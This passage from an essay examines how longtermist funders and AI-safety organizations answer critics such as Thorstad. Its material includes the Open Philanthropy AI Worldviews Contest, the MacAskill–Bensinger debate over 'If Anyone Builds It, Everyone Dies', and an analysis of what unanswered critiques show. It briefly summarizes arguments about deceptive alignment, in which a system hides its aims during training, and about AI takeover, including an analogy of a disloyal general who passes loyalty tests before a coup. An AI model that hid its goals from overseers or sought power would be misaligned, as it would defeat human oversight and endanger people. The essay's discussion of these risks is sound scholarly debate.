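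Thorstad worries about the effect of such money. He said that because academia has little money, philanthropists can build up a field simply by paying people to enter it, and that he had accepted many such grants himself. He still criticized longtermism, but funding may affect which other critics can afford to spend years on the subject. The closure of the Global Priorities Institute also leaves one fewer place that might hire them.

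### Prizes for disagreement

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest is the clearest case of a funder asking outsiders to change its mind about AI. The contest invited work that might affect Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that there were 135 entries and that six won prizes.

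Most of the winners argued for less alarm. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets aren't pricing in the arrival of advanced AI, whether safe or dangerous, within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the same amount for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become capable and misaligned. David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims during training, at under 1% by default. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe, and Bates argued that people mishandle their uncertainty about the risk. The sixth winner, Zach Freitas-Groff, estimated the chance of an AI takeover from the record of comparable events, which is similar to the evidence Thorstad has asked for.

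The judges didn't endorse everything they rewarded. Schukraft explains that they sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. A prize like this therefore shows that the judges read an argument and thought others should read it too. This report counts that as notice, which isn't necessarily a concession. The announcement doesn't mention any estimate or grant that changed as a result.

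Open Philanthropy awarded a further $75,000 in prize money to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which participants tried to forecast existential risks and persuade one another. It called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future work.

Open Philanthropy also funded a closer exchange between the two sides. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with experts who were worried about AI. The organizers asked the participants to look for cruxes, which are events that would change one side's estimate a lot, most of them to be settled by 2030. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31, which suggests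 that these skeptics weren't dismissing the arguments without reading them.

Looking for cruxes seems a better use of a funder's money than another prize essay. An essay can win a prize without changing anything, but a person who names a crux has said in advance what would change their mind, and others can later check whether it did.

### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book gave philosophers an unusually bold claim to criticize. MacAskill posted a short review on Twitter that more than a hundred thousand people saw. He had expected the strongest version of arguments he already doubted, and was disappointed to find what he thought was a weaker one.

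Much of the review concerned an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a trained mind may want something its trainers never intended. MacAskill accepted the analogy as a way of explaining training to beginners but thought it a poor guide to how hard alignment is, since AI developers have tools that evolution lacked. He also thought present systems are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. He expected each generation of AI to help people align the next one, and thought the book skipped over the period when this would happen.

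Bensinger works in communications at MIRI and posts his own views. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he agreed that developers have tools evolution lacked but thought them very unlikely to be enough in a race. He wrote that the evolution analogy illustrates one specific point, that the link between what training rewards and what a mind ends up wanting is complicated. In his view, developers can find patches that look convincing and then fail under pressure.

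Bensinger also denied that the case needs sudden progress. By analogy, a general who receives only one new soldier a day will still eventually have an army large enough for a coup, and tests of his loyalty before then may not predict what he does afterward. In the book's disaster story, Bensinger added, AI stalls at about the human level, so the story doesn't rely on an intelligence explosion. If that is right, Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis leave much of the book's case intact, and critics have to challenge its claims about what AI systems would want.

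The analogy of the general works only if he wants a coup. It shows that gradual progress doesn't remove the danger from a disloyal system, but not that the system will be disloyal. In his reply, MacAskill mainly questioned how Yudkowsky and Soares could be confident that all the safety work people might do, with help from AI systems, would be so inadequate that only a global halt could make a difference.

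Much of the exchange was about what MacAskill believed. Bensinger had read him as urging governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. MacAskill called this a misunderstanding. He put the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, with his own view toward the lower end, and wanted people to pursue many safety measures at once, including ways to slow AI development later. He conceded that he had badly worded a sentence about regulating computing power, and he had some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound worried enough. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident in his reading and should have asked MacAskill to choose between possible positions instead of guessing.

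Bensinger had also argued that MacAskill's optimism depended on five doubtful claims all being true, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin. This was fair, because the title is a much stronger prediction. The weaker claim may still be the one that matters for policy, as Bensinger said, but arguing for it doesn't establish the book's prediction.

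MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will see three to five years of progress in one year. He gives a much larger explosion a probability of 10–20%. A leading longtermist thus thinks the strong kind of growth that Thorstad criticizes is unlikely, and mostly expects something closer to the weak kind.

Other exchanges about the book followed a similar course. Clara Collier, a magazine editor, reviewed it critically, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* responded. Collier then agreed that she had overstated the book's view of sudden progress, but she stood by a narrower objection that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first human-level AI is radically unlike earlier systems. Her position on this point is incompatible with Bensinger's, so the exchange at least clarified their disagreement.

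One search found no reply to MacAskill by Yudkowsky or Soares themselves, though either may have answered him somewhere the search didn't cover. Bensinger's post came close to an official answer, because it quoted a private remark by Yudkowsky and drew on arguments from several people at MIRI.

MacAskill also gave an example of how such arguments can affect funding without anyone examining their premises. He tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person took the danger very seriously but assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered hopeless, and the conversation went nowhere. MacAskill suspected that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was partly to blame.

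### Replies from four organizations

Mathers and the disheartened reader of Thorstad's blog wanted to hear from organizations. Four are especially relevant: Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), 80,000 Hours, MIRI and Forethought. One could look for their replies by searching for Thorstad, Gallow, and Müller and Cannon by name in reply papers, forum threads and the organizations' own announcements. This is less thorough than a full search of the four websites, and it would miss internal memos and replies that don't name the critics, so finding no reply this way would not show that none exists.

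Replies to Thorstad can be traced to two of the four. Open Philanthropy commissioned his review of Carlsmith's report and let Carlsmith publish it with responses. Davidson, who works at Forethought, co-wrote *Rebooting the singularity*. Both replies concern AI, and neither addresses his arguments about background risk, falling birth rates or the scope of longtermism, the ones Mathers asked about.

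The search found no reply to Thorstad from 80,000 Hours or MIRI. The disheartened reader had also named 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy as organizations that hadn't visibly engaged with Thorstad's papers. MIRI has had less to answer than one might think. Thorstad planned to criticize an early power-seeking theorem by MIRI researchers, but he expected journal referees to cut that part of his paper and meant to put it on his blog instead.

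The same search found no reply from any of the four to Gallow or to Müller and Cannon, though both critiques reached the forums where AI safety researchers talk. The known replies are from academics, with Tarsney responding to Gallow and Häggström to Müller and Cannon.

The most obvious gap is still the one that reader pointed to, the lack of a published model of longtermist spending that includes background risk. Ord and Shulman both defended optimistic assumptions about that risk, but they wrote as individuals in online discussions, and I found no funder that had put such assumptions into its own model.

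## Why replies are rare and what silence shows

Thorstad's papers on AI have drawn full-length replies, while his papers on the value of the future have mostly drawn forum comments. Several people in the discussion that Mathers started in May 2025 tried to explain the difference. The explanation matters because an outsider can't easily tell whether people who leave an objection unanswered think it is hopeless, can't answer it, or never read it.

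### Old objections and specialists who moved on

According to Trammell, people who knew the literature at first skimmed Thorstad's papers, thought earlier work had already dealt with the objections, and moved on. Newcomers saw no response and assumed there wasn't one. By the time Thorstad's arguments had spread and a reply began to look worthwhile, the few people who had developed the case for longtermism had mostly moved to other projects. Trammell thought they moved mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which convinced them that philosophical work on AI would be more valuable.

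The first stage fits some papers better than others. It fits *The scope of longtermism*, which does not refute either premise of Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid argument. But Trammell also said that some new arguments had appeared by the time a reply seemed worthwhile, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that earlier work had refuted every important argument. Ord, who knows this literature well, wished Thorstad had developed a point from one of his footnotes.

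Directing people to an earlier answer also takes only a few minutes. When Trammell did so, forum readers gave his comment 148 points, more than they gave Mathers's question, so there was some demand for such a reply.

Others in Mathers's discussion suggested more answers. Ryan Greenblatt linked to Shulman's comment on the time of perils and added that natural selection would probably raise birth rates eventually. Leonard Dung suggested Tarsney's paper on the epistemic challenge. Mathers noticed that it was older than Thorstad's blog posts but thought people might still regard it as the answer. Another reader mentioned a survey of models of future risk and population by Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to effective altruism. So some of the apparent silence arose because answers were hard to find. They were scattered across comments and papers, some of them older than Thorstad's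 posts.

A participant called JWS thought instead that so few people were defending longtermism because it had lost momentum. JWS blamed the bad reaction of intellectuals outside the movement to its public launch in 2022, and the collapse of FTX soon after MacAskill's book came out. As evidence, JWS pointed out that the forum's top eight posts on longtermism were all about three years old, and that only three of the top twenty were more recent. Trammell agreed that the collapse had given the word "longtermism" a bad association, but thought this had only slightly affected what the specialists chose to work on.

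The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed. Under either explanation, we would also expect Thorstad's AI papers to get longer replies than his papers on the value of the future. Trammell's explanation seems more likely to be right about the specialists, since he appears to know some of them and JWS admitted to having no contact with that circle. But Trammell was giving an impression, and nobody seems to have asked the specialists.

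Neither explanation excuses an organization that still relies on longtermism from replying. JWS wanted any such organization to publish the model behind its AI policy work, including how long it expects the time of perils to last, how much a policy would reduce the risk, and what evidence supports those estimates. Faster progress in AI makes that request more urgent because more money now depends on the answer.

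### How often philosophers answer anyone

There seems to be no direct count of how often philosophy papers receive a published reply, but citations give a rough idea. In *How Often Are Philosophy Articles Actually Cited?* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel took a random sample of 90 articles published in 2012 by six general philosophy journals. Ten years later, the median article had 20 citations on Google Scholar, and only three had none. In the two most prestigious journals, the median was 36. Brian Weatherson, commenting on Daily Nous' *Philosophy Has High Rate of Uncited Publications*, used a different database and found that 331 of 375 articles (88%) from 2012 in nine leading journals had been cited at least once.

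Most articles therefore get noticed, but few citations are critical. Petrovich (2018), in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy*, classified every reference in 60 papers published in leading journals of analytic philosophy between 1950 and 2009. Overall, 23% of the references were critical of the work they cited. That share fell from about 31% in the 1950s to about 10% in the 2000s, while the average number of references per paper rose from 9 to 44. Much of that increase came from neutral references that point readers to other work on the topic.

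If 10% of citations are critical, an article with the median 20 citations in ten years gets about two critical ones. An article from one of the most prestigious journals gets about one critical citation in its first three years, if citations arrive at a steady rate. Most critical citations are probably brief, because an author who cites 44 works and criticizes four or five of them can't discuss each one at length. These estimates are rough, since Google Scholar includes citations from many kinds of work that Petrovich didn't study.

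By this standard, Thorstad has received far more attention than most philosophers.

Journals also make replies difficult to publish. Some don't print replies at all, and nearly all the others accept only replies to their own articles, so a reply rejected by one journal can rarely be sent to another. PJIP, a project that surveys philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals. The rate was 1.5% at *Ethics* and 3.3% at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, the journals that published Thorstad's two main papers on the value of reducing existential risk. If five people each sent *Ethics* a reply to Thorstad, and each reply had the same chance as an ordinary submission, there would be a 93% chance that none were accepted. Short replies may be accepted more often, but a lack of replies in *Ethics* is still only weak evidence that nobody has one.

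The sciences have more direct figures. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined 330 leading journals in 22 fields, not including philosophy. More than a third didn't accept critiques of published articles. In those that did, only 39 of 2,066 articles from 2018 (1.9%) had a published critique linked to them.

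Those 39 articles drew 58 critiques, and the original authors replied to 44. In 41 of those replies, they said their main conclusions hadn't changed. Only two critiques led to a correction. So scientists usually answer a critique that a journal publishes alongside their work, but they almost never concede much. A paper in *Science* or *Nature* probably wouldn't have had more effect than Thorstad's.

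These figures describe scholars replying to other scholars, so they are a poor excuse for a funder that doesn't explain its reasoning.

### Whether to answer work that no journal has reviewed

Thorstad told Into AI Safety that academics generally have "a pretty high bar" for responding to work, and forum posts fall below it. Critics may therefore wait for a journal article that defenders don't plan to write. Defenders who work outside universities have little reason to publish in journals.

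Thorstad argues that peer review matters because most readers can't check specialized work themselves and have to rely on people who can. A good journal chooses experts in the subject as reviewers. They are anonymous, so they can be blunt, and the editors can demand changes or reject the paper on their advice. On a forum, anyone can comment, and the comments come after publication.

Thorstad thinks the reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned had a similar weakness. The reviewers knew the author and the funder would see their names, which gave them a reason to be polite. He had also never heard of a negative review stopping a report. His own review of Carlsmith's report appeared under his name and gave the lowest estimate of the risk, which is slight evidence against the worry that politeness softened the reviews.

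He also cites evidence that reviewers have good judgment. Li and Agha studied projects funded by the United States National Institutes of Health and found that those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. Card and DellaVigna found that papers submitted to four top economics journals got more citations if referees had recommended them more strongly. In a survey of researchers, 89% said that peer review had improved their last published paper. The first two studies show that reviewers can recognize work that other academics will use, which isn't quite the same as recognizing work that is correct.

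Heesen and Bright (2020), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, argue for abolishing peer review before publication because, wherever we can predict the effects with reasonable confidence, they are good or neutral. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) replied in the same journal that Heesen and Bright had overlooked the burden of changing the system, some ways the present system avoids bias, and the problems that more published papers would cause.

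More specifically, reviewers may be biased against new ideas and in favor of famous authors. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) traces both problems back to early research on peer review. A bias against new ideas would be especially damaging here, because people who warn about AI are predicting something that has never happened. Review can also keep out criticism, as Thorstad found when he submitted his paper on power-seeking theorems.

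Journals are also slow. Thorstad's article on the singularity hypothesis appeared about three years after he chose the subject. By late 2026, some of the evidence bearing on his argument was only weeks old.

Peer review is a sensible way to choose what to read when you can't judge the work yourself, but the lack of it is a much weaker reason to leave an argument unanswered once you have read and understood it. Ord's reply to Thorstad would be no stronger in *Ethics* than it is on a forum. Thorstad also applies his own rule loosely, since he has answered objections on the forum at some length.

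### The same standards for critics

If work that hasn't been peer reviewed doesn't need an answer, that also applies to Thorstad's blog. He has said that a typical post takes him about four hours and a typical paper about four months. The rule would excuse defenders from answering his posts on Carlsmith's report and most of the popular arguments that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed, but not his article in *Ethics*.

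Critics leave objections unanswered too. Trammell emailed one to Thorstad, who by Trammell's account was too busy to consider it. That is plausible for an untenured professor with a book to finish, and it tells us almost nothing about whether the objection is any good. MacAskill reportedly gave Cremer the same explanation when she sent him her proposals for reform. Anyone who accepts it from Thorstad should accept it from MacAskill, at least as a reason why one busy person didn't send a proper answer.

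Some defenders think many critics don't deserve a reply. Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, complained in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* that philosophers' commentaries were often "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". He was mainly discussing reviews and essays about global poverty, not AI, that John Gray, Amia Srinivasan and others wrote in 2015 and 2016. He thought they mostly repeated objections to utilitarianism that Bernard Williams had made in the 1970s, without adding to or defending them.

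One of these objections is that morality can't require people to treat their own projects and relationships as no more important than anyone else's. McMahan replied that if this excuses me from saving a stranger, it should also excuse me from the duty not to kill one when killing the stranger would matter as much to my projects. Critics also complained that effective altruists neglect political institutions. McMahan compared this to condemning a doctor for treating the victims of war instead of working to end its causes.

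McMahan concluded that effective altruists could safely ignore many of their philosophical critics. But he thought they had to take seriously economists such as Angus Deaton, who had evidence that foreign aid can undermine governments and help dictators stay in power.

McMahan's complaint about tone may be fair, but a rude critic can still be right. An objection isn't wrong because it is fifty years old either, though its critics may reasonably ask what is new. McMahan advises ignoring many critics, but he answered their arguments as well as complaining about them, and that is a better example of how to treat critics than his advice.

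The same advice favors Thorstad. McMahan praised the best economists for being respectful and for sharing the movement's ends while disagreeing about priorities and means. That describes most of Thorstad's work fairly well, but not Crary's, which rejects the movement's whole method of comparing outcomes. If effective altruists answered only critics who share their goals and methods, they would rarely have to defend those goals or methods.

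Philosophers sometimes find effective altruists condescending too. Thorstad warned on the forum that accusing critics of elementary mistakes about uncertainty would drive away "the few philosophers still genuinely willing" to have a serious conversation. If he is right that only a few are left, careless replies may make future exchanges rarer.

### What silence is evidence of

Silence supports a critique only if sound critiques go unanswered more often than unsound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people leave a sound critique unanswered 80% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that the critique is sound by

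0.80 / 0.70 ≈ 1.14.

If a sound critique gets a reply 20% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, someone who starts out thinking a critique is 50% likely to be sound should raise that to about 53% if nobody replies. If somebody does reply, they should lower it to 40% before reading the reply. They would usually learn far more from reading it.

Organizations that share donors, former colleagues and favorite papers are likely to be silent for the same reasons, so we can't count each silence as a separate piece of evidence. If four organizations were silent for unrelated reasons, we would multiply the odds by 1.14 four times, which would raise 50% to 63%. If they all followed one another, four silences would be no more evidence than one.

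Silence can even count against a critique. McMahan was willing to let effective altruists ignore weak critics, and Trammell thought specialists ignored Thorstad's papers because they saw nothing new in them. If people mostly ignore objections that seem weak, and are usually right about which ones are weak, unsound critiques will go unanswered more often than sound ones. The next table compares three cases, again with invented numbers.

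| Who is silent | Sound critiques left unanswered | Unsound critiques left unanswered | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy philosophers | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| Experts who ignore weak objections | 70% | 80% | 0.88 | 47% |
| An organization that has promised to answer | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |

Suppose an organization bases large grants on the disputed premise and has promised to answer serious criticism. It knows about the critique, has staff who could answer it, and has had plenty of time. It would gain much from publishing a good answer, so its silence is some reason to suspect that it doesn't have one.

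Open Philanthropy fits this description only partly. It made large grants and paid for criticism, but paying for criticism doesn't commit a funder to answering it. Its AI safety grants also may not have depended on the disputed premise, since Mathers himself acknowledged that such work might be worth funding just to protect people alive today. Those grants do depend on AI being dangerous, so a funder's silence about whether AI systems would seek power would be more worrying than its silence about birth rates over the next million years.

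Failing to find a reply is weaker evidence that a critique is sound than knowing there was none, because a reply may be in a podcast or a long comment thread, or may not name the critic. In the last row of the table, the organization answers 40% of sound critiques and 80% of unsound ones. If a search found each answer only half the time, it would find nothing for 80% of sound critiques and 60% of unsound ones. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds that the critique is sound by only 1.33, raising the probability from 50% to 57%, whereas actual silence would raise it to 75%.
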